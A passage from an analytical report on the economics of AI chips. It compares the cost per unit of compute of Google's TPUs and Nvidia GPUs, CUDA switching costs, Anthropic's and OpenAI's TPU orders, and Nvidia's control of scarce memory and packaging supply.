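Because the prices are uncertain, the 45% could be anything from 37% to 53%. Combining the top of Epoch AI's price range for the TPU with the bottom of its range for the B300 gives a k of 2.4, and the opposite combination gives 4.6.

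TPUs also seem to have become more expensive per unit of computing power. Broadcom's reported revenue for its fiscal third quarter and its forecast for the fourth imply about $20 billion of AI revenue between July and September 2026. If custom chips made up 73% of that, they brought in $14.6 billion. HSBC expected Google to account for 78% of Broadcom's custom chip revenue in 2026, and Anthropic also buys TPUs from Broadcom, so TPUs probably brought in between $11.4 billion and $14.6 billion. Spread over 800,000 chips, that is $14,000–18,000 per chip, or $5,700–7,300 per H100e. At those prices, if 20% of spending went to TPUs and the rest to B300s, TPUs would provide 37% to 43% of the computing power. Nvidia's Rubin chips would presumably cost less per H100e, which would further narrow the gap between the two shares.

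### Where the price difference comes from

Differences in manufacturing cost explain very little of the gap. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs about $6,400 to produce, or $2,500 per H100e. A TPU v7 costs about $5,000, or $2,200 per H100e. If both sold at cost, k would be about 1.2, and a 20% share of spending on TPUs would buy 23% of computing power.

Most of the gap therefore comes from the sellers' margins. Broadcom probably keeps around 60% of what Google pays, while Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia keeps 75–80% of the price of a B200. Raising a seller's margin from 60% to 80% doubles the price, from 2.5 to five times the production cost. At a margin of 79%, a TPU v7 would cost $24,000, so the doubled price in the example is roughly what Google would pay if Broadcom earned Nvidia's margin.

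The AMD row in the table supports this explanation. AMD's MI355X is also a GPU sold on the open market, but it costs about a third less per H100e than Nvidia's B300. As long as Nvidia keeps its margin, its share of spending will exceed its share of computing power.

Part of Nvidia's margin pays for chip design and software work that Google does itself for its TPUs. Google's payments to Broadcom do not include the salaries of its own TPU architects and programmers. Epoch AI says that using procurement cost for TPUs and Trainiums makes them look cheaper than they would probably be for an outside buyer.

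The prices also cover different equipment. The TPU figure is for the module alone. The B300 figure is based on the price of a 72-GPU rack. Epoch AI subtracts the cost of networking, but the figure still includes some of the cost of other server parts. Apple reportedly paid $3.7–4 million for such a rack, or $51,000–55,000 per GPU.

Epoch AI includes memory in the cost of a TPU, but CRN reports that Broadcom does not supply memory to its customers. If Google pays the memory makers directly, Broadcom receives less than $12,000 per chip, and dividing its revenue by $12,000 underestimates the number of TPUs. The estimate of Google's spending would also be too low, because Broadcom's revenue would not include Google's payments for memory.

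When Google sells TPUs to outside customers, the recorded price is higher still, because it includes Google's margin and more equipment. Tan expects Broadcom to ship $350 billion of AI chips and networking in two years, for about 30 gigawatts of data centres, or about $12 billion per gigawatt. Morgan Stanley's forecast of Google's TPU system sales in 2027 works out at $26 billion per gigawatt.

### What H100e leaves out

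Buyers evidently value more than a chip's speed at 8-bit operations. Nvidia's B300 has the same H100e rating as the B200, but has about 100 GB more memory and costs about $6,000 more. The H200 and H100 are also rated the same, at one H100e each, though the H200 has 141 GB of memory and the H100 has 80 GB.

The choice of 8-bit arithmetic also affects the custom share. Epoch AI's work on price and performance instead uses total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in each number. The B300 rates about 1.5 times as high on that measure as on H100e, because it is especially fast at 4-bit arithmetic. If the TPU v7 gains nothing from shorter numbers, k falls from 3.3 to 2.2, and a 20% share of spending gives custom chips about 35% of computing power instead of 45%. The measure suits buyers who run models in 4-bit form, but it overstates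 the B300's performance for everyone else.

Memory and networking matter most in inference. A chip has to read much of the model from memory to write each word of an answer, so its multipliers often sit idle while data arrives. Large models also need many chips working together, and slow links between them add to the delay. Epoch AI considers H100e most accurate for training, where arithmetic is usually what limits speed.

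In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index to deal with this. The index, described in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026), combines arithmetic speed with memory and communication between chips. A companion piece, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li), applies it to agentic work, in which a model carries out a long task in many steps. Capacity for such work grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Newly delivered chips therefore added 3.6 times the starting capacity and 1.6 times the starting computing power, which means they had about 2.3 times as much agentic inference capacity per H100e as the older stock.

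On balance, the index probably lowers the custom share for chips sold in 2025. Blackwell GPUs, usually linked in racks of 72, supplied most of that year's new computing power. The TPU v6e, a cheap chip with relatively little memory, supplied about two-thirds of the custom computing power delivered in the third quarter. Trainium2 has the opposite effect, since it has about as much memory as an H100 and only two-thirds of the arithmetic speed, but there was much less of it. The TPU v7 is a larger chip with more memory, so the index may be more favorable to custom chips sold in 2026.

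Measured performance also suggests a smaller gap than rated performance does. SemiAnalysis published the first third-party inference results for the TPU v7 in *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (2026), using the open model Qwen 3.5 in 8-bit form. Shan, Ibarra and Quilici (2026), in *The Iron(wood) Throne*, summarise the result as up to 50% more performance per dollar than the B200 or B300. The rated advantage is 2.8-fold over the B200 and 3.3-fold over the B300. The comparison is loose because the cost of running a chip in such tests usually includes more than its purchase price. But if k were 1.5, 20% of spending would buy only 27% of useful computing power. The test also used single questions and answers, whereas many TPU customers had asked for results on long agentic tasks.

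Each of these shares includes some chips that are not yet in use. Tan told analysts that Broadcom could ship "significantly more" than it forecasts, and that he worries whether customers can install the chips on time. He named memory shortages and delays in data-centre construction as possible causes. Both could also delay Nvidia's customers, so idle chips probably distort the totals more than the shares.

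## Whether custom chips are eroding Nvidia's dominance

Nvidia is dominant in at least three senses, and custom chips could weaken it in one without affecting the others. It has the largest share of the accelerator market. It has the pricing power to sell its products for about four times what they cost to make. It also controls things that other companies need, mainly its CUDA programming software and the manufacturing capacity it has reserved years ahead.

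The forecasts show the most erosion in market share. DIGITIMES expects Nvidia's share of units to fall from 49% in 2026 to 35% in 2027, which would still be the largest share. But Nvidia starts from a very high base. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Wall Street expected Nvidia to take more than a third of the whole semiconductor industry's revenue in 2026.

The argument that custom chips threaten the rest of Nvidia's position is roughly that they do the same work for less money, and that the largest buyers can afford to rewrite their software for them and are starting to place large orders. If manufacturers can make enough of these chips, the argument goes, Nvidia will have to cut its prices or lose sales. The early steps have good evidence behind them, but the conclusion has much less.

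### What the same work costs

Total cost of ownership is a better basis for comparison than chip price because it includes networking, power and buildings. In *TPUv7*, published by SemiAnalysis, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) compared Google's TPU v7 with Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems. They estimated that the total cost to Google is about 44% lower for a TPU than for a GB200 GPU, and that the TPU's peak speed is about 10% lower. Per unit of rated speed, Google therefore pays about 62% of the Nvidia cost (0.56 / 0.9). On chip prices alone, it would pay about 36%. The gap is probably narrower on total cost because electricity and buildings cost about the same for either chip.

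Anthropic pays more for TPUs than Google does, because Google adds a margin when it rents them out. Patel and colleagues estimate that Anthropic pays $1.60 per TPU-hour, about 41% less than the hourly cost of a GB300.

No chip reaches its rated speed on real work. Patel and colleagues assume that a GB300 manages 30% of its rated speed in training, and calculate how low a TPU's utilisation could fall before the two cost the same per useful operation. The break-even is 15% for Google and 19% for Anthropic. At any other level,

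saving = 1 − (break-even utilisation / achieved utilisation)

| TPU utilisation | Google's saving | Anthropic's saving |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 62% | 52% |
| 30% | 50% | 37% |
| 20% | 25% | 5% |
| 15% | none | costs 27% more |

Patel and colleagues think Anthropic can reach 40% of a TPU's rated speed, partly because it employs former Google compiler experts. They also argue that Nvidia overstates its chips' speeds by assuming a clock frequency they can't sustain. Even in tests designed to maximise speed, Blackwell reached only between 70% and 80% of its rating. These are reasons to expect a higher percentage from a TPU than from an Nvidia chip, but 40% is still an assumption. If both chips ran at 30%, Anthropic would save 37%. A less skilled customer who got only 20% from a TPU would save almost nothing.

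The comparison also predates Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, which brought in $20 billion in their first quarter, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026).

### Whether Nvidia has had to cut its prices

Patel and colleagues also claim that OpenAI saved about 30% on its entire Nvidia fleet before deploying any TPUs. In their account, Nvidia wanted to keep its position at the leading AI developers, but price cuts would have lowered its margins and alarmed investors. It therefore offered to invest in its customers, which worked like a rebate.

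The sequence of events gives this some support. According to Parekh, OpenAI rented TPUs in 2025, then signed a new agreement with Nvidia and said it had no plans to use Google's chips for now. But Nvidia gets shares in return for its money. If the shares are worth what it paid, OpenAI received financing rather than a discount, and Nvidia gave up less than the 30%.

Nvidia's reported gross margin shows no sign of a price cut so far. It was 74.8% in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, up from 73.4% a year earlier. This is a weak test of the OpenAI claim, though, because investing in a customer doesn't reduce Nvidia's gross margin. Even an open discount might be hard to see. Nvidia expects the leading AI developers to supply about 15% of its data-centre revenue this year, so a 30% discount for them would lower a 75% margin by only about one percentage point.

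Nvidia forecasts a larger fall in its margin, to 71–72% in the current quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Either a 12% cut in prices or a 14% rise in costs would cause a drop of that size. Shilov reports that rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing, which suggests that costs are the cause. Nvidia expects the margin to recover only to 72–73% in the fiscal year ending January 2028, according to Eastmoney's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026), a Chinese transcript of the company's November earnings call. So Nvidia does not expect to pass all of the cost increase on to its customers. Competition could be one reason, but the margin alone is not enough to confirm that.

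A shortage also makes Nvidia's margin a poor measure of competition, because the company doesn't have to lower its prices to match a cheaper TPU while buyers compete for every available chip. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and now its interim chief executive, said on the same call that some customers were renewing multi-year rentals of Hopper GPUs at up to twice the original price. The rental price of a B300 had risen by more than 60% since its launch. The effect of custom chips on Nvidia's pricing power will be easier to judge once supply catches up with demand.

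### CUDA and the cost of switching

CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, deters companies from switching to other chips because so much AI code depends on it. Programmers who use Nvidia's GPUs can draw on open-source libraries developed over years, including fast versions of the operations that language models need. A company that moves to TPUs has to replace its CUDA code, check that its models still behave correctly and then make them run fast.

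The last step can require a new method because the chips have different strengths. Many large models send each token (a word or part of a word) to a few specialised sub-networks called experts. A common method is to sort the tokens by expert first. TPUs are slow at sorting, so Google's engineers wrote a version that avoids it. One of them reported that it ran three to four times as fast.

Google added to the difficulty by building its TPU software mainly for its own staff. It fully supported its own programming framework, JAX, but gave much less support to PyTorch, which many outside developers use. Some research teams at Meta used TPUs through PyTorch from 2020, but the software was awkward and Meta cancelled the contracts in 2023. In October 2025 Google said it would build proper PyTorch support, which Patel and colleagues believe is mainly for Meta. When they wrote, Google still kept the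 TPU's compiler and runtime software closed, so outside users could not trace some of their own errors.

Most of this cost is fixed, while the saving grows with the amount a company spends. Suppose it costs $100 million a year to adapt and maintain software for TPUs, and TPUs save 37%. Switching would save money for any company that would otherwise spend more than about $270 million a year on Nvidia systems. Anthropic and OpenAI spend far more than that, while a university or hospital spends far less. Parekh notes that OpenAI has advertised for an engineer to lead efforts to make its models run well on TPUs.

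SemiAnalysis tested the value of CUDA for agentic work in August 2026. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes the benchmark, which runs on more than 1,000 chips and simulates long coding sessions with many turns, tool calls and up to a million tokens of context. Nvidia's chips did very well on many leading models, and AMD's chips did well on some, even though they use AMD's own software instead of CUDA.

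That first release covered only GPUs, six types from Nvidia and three from AMD. SemiAnalysis planned to add TPUs later in the year but did not list Trainium. AgentX's results so far are therefore evidence about Nvidia's lead over AMD, but they can't settle whether CUDA protects Nvidia from custom chips. The omission may also put TPU users at a disadvantage. SemiAnalysis counts more than 70 improvements that programmers made to open-source inference software using AgentX as a guide, and they presumably tuned most of these on the chips in the test.

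Some reports say Nvidia is gaining ground in inference. Chen (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition*, reported in June that the company's dominance was spreading from training into inference. *Analysts home in on Nvidia’s inference market share following an earnings win* quotes Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, telling analysts in May that "our share of inference is growing very quickly". Nvidia's share of inference could grow even while its share of chips falls, because Blackwell racks suit long agentic tasks and owners can move older GPUs from training to inference. But Huang's claim is hard to compare with the shipment forecasts, since a share of inference could refer to tokens, revenue or chips.

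### The October 2026 orders

Parekh describes three developments in late October that showed large Nvidia customers turning to TPUs. The Information reported that OpenAI plans to buy TPUs, on unknown terms. Oracle announced that it will offer Google's eighth-generation TPUs from 2027, becoming the first major cloud company outside Google to do so. In its filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic disclosed roughly $400 billion in TPU-linked spending, about half of its total computing commitments.

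That $400 billion is less firm than it sounds:

| Part of the total | Amount | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year leases of TPU systems through Broadcom | $161.2 billion | Committed, all for TPUs |
| Contract with Google Cloud | $114.5 billion | Committed, but the filing does not give the TPU portion |
| Further TPU computing, 2028–2031 | $125–150 billion | Anthropic's estimate of what it could spend |

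Anthropic has committed about $276 billion, including at least $161 billion to lease TPUs. Spread evenly over five years, the TPU leases come to about $32 billion a year. Nvidia's data-centre business took in more than three times that annual amount in its latest quarter.

OpenAI's plan doesn't mean it is leaving Nvidia either. Huang wrote in August that OpenAI had committed to spend roughly $600 billion on Nvidia servers through 2030. That same month, Nvidia agreed to provide more than $100 billion in credit support for an OpenAI data centre in Ohio that will use only Nvidia's chips. Nvidia is evidently willing to take on considerable financial risk to keep this customer, and the cost of that risk wouldn't appear in its gross margin either.

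Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers, which design their own chips, are growing very fast but more slowly than its sales to other data-centre customers. This fits a mild version of the erosion argument. secwatch.observer reports that hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion of revenue in the latest quarter and other data-centre customers for $47.5 billion. Revenue from the other customers had grown 195% in a year and total data-centre revenue had grown 110%, so hyperscaler revenue must have grown about 71%.

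Nvidia argues that rivals will struggle to reach the other group. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes it as hundreds of thousands of companies that want a platform that "just works" and has CUDA libraries for every industry. Nvidia is probably right about a typical manufacturer or hospital. But Kress said the latest quarter's growth in this group came mainly from specialist AI cloud companies and from AI developers building their own data centres. These are large, technically skilled buyers, and some could use TPUs.

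Nvidia's investments in cloud companies may discourage them from using competing chips. Patel and colleagues say that CoreWeave, Nebius, Lambda and others in which Nvidia has a stake have a strong incentive to avoid such chips. TPU owners have turned to Fluidstack and to former cryptocurrency miners to host their machines.

### Who gets the scarce components

A cheaper chip helps only if someone can make it in volume. Epoch AI estimates how much advanced silicon, packaging and memory the leading designers consume. Its supply totals and chip counts give a rough picture of Nvidia's position among the chips sold in the third quarter of 2025:

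| Component | Nvidia's approximate use |
|---|---|
| Advanced silicon wafers (3 and 5 nm) | Under 10% of world supply |
| CoWoS packaging | 45–60% of TSMC's capacity |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | At least 74% of the amount in Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips combined |

The silicon figure assumes at least two dozen usable dies per wafer, and the packaging figure assumes a base of 2,500 to 3,000 square millimetres for each Nvidia chip. The memory figure counts every Blackwell GPU as a B200, which has less memory than a B300, so Nvidia's true share was higher. Google's chips held about 14% of the memory and Amazon's about 12%. Those shares are low for the number of chips the two companies received, because most of the chips were TPU v6e, which have two stacks of memory, compared with five on an H100.

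Nvidia secures these components by ordering far ahead. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the latest quarter, when its production costs were about $29 billion. At that rate the commitments would cover more than three years of production, though less if Nvidia keeps growing. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that the agreements run through the end of the decade. Memory makers can't supply Google's TPUs with output they have promised to Nvidia, however good the TPUs are.

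Nvidia also held a $3.8 billion stockpile of raw materials in January 2026, at the end of its 2026 financial year. Epoch AI assumes that the part meant for data-centre GPUs was mostly memory. Under its assumptions about when Nvidia bought that memory, stockpiling could have taken up to 18% of the world's HBM in the last quarter of 2025.

Nvidia still faces shortages despite the supply it has reserved. DIGITIMES reports that the company is considering versions of its Rubin Ultra chip with less memory. Its supply commitments could also leave it paying for components it no longer needs if customers move to custom chips faster than it expects. Google has had trouble finding places to put its TPUs. Patel and colleagues thought in 2025 that Google's main bottleneck was power, and that the company made it worse by taking up to three years to sign a contract with a new data-centre supplier.

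### Growth with a falling share

Nvidia can lose share and still sell more because the market is growing so quickly. DIGITIMES forecasts that Nvidia will ship 18% more chips in 2027 despite its smaller share. *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Nvidia expects its revenue to grow 75% in the fiscal year ending January 2028, up from an earlier forecast of 70%.

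For both forecasts to be right, Nvidia's revenue per high-end chip shipped would have to rise by about 48%. Part of the increase could come from more expensive Rubin systems and from other products, since Kress expects revenue from Nvidia's ordinary processors to more than double. DIGITIMES may also be underestimating Nvidia's shipments. Either way, Nvidia's sales would rise by three-quarters, while Broadcom's targets imply that its AI revenue will roughly double over a similar period, so Nvidia's share of spending would probably fall a little.

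Nvidia's sales are rising, but they might have risen faster without competition from custom chips. When memory and packaging are scarce, each TPU uses components that could have gone into a GPU.

Huang rejected the idea that custom chips would overtake GPUs in shipments. "I don't think so. And it doesn't make sense," he told reporters in Taipei in January (Gairola, 2026, *Jensen Huang Has No Fear Of Custom Chips From Tech Giants*). DIGITIMES and JPMorgan now expect this to happen in 2027. Kress has been more cautious than Huang. She told analysts that Nvidia was confident in its pricing because it designs the hardware and software together, but she did not rule out adjusting prices in response to competition.

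Kerravala argues that Nvidia's systems, software and supply chain have always protected it more than its chips have. He points out that hyperscalers put Vera Rubin into production in about a month, half the time the first Blackwell racks took. A buyer who needs capacity immediately may pay more for equipment that works sooner.

Nvidia has also started to sell a more specialised chip of its own. TrendForce describes a system in which Vera Rubin GPUs read the prompt and handle the steps of inference that need a lot of memory, while racks of chips based on Groq's designs generate the answer, a step limited mainly by memory speed. Each Groq chip has only 500 megabytes of very fast memory, so it can't run a large model alone, and customers who want its speed will also need Nvidia's GPUs.
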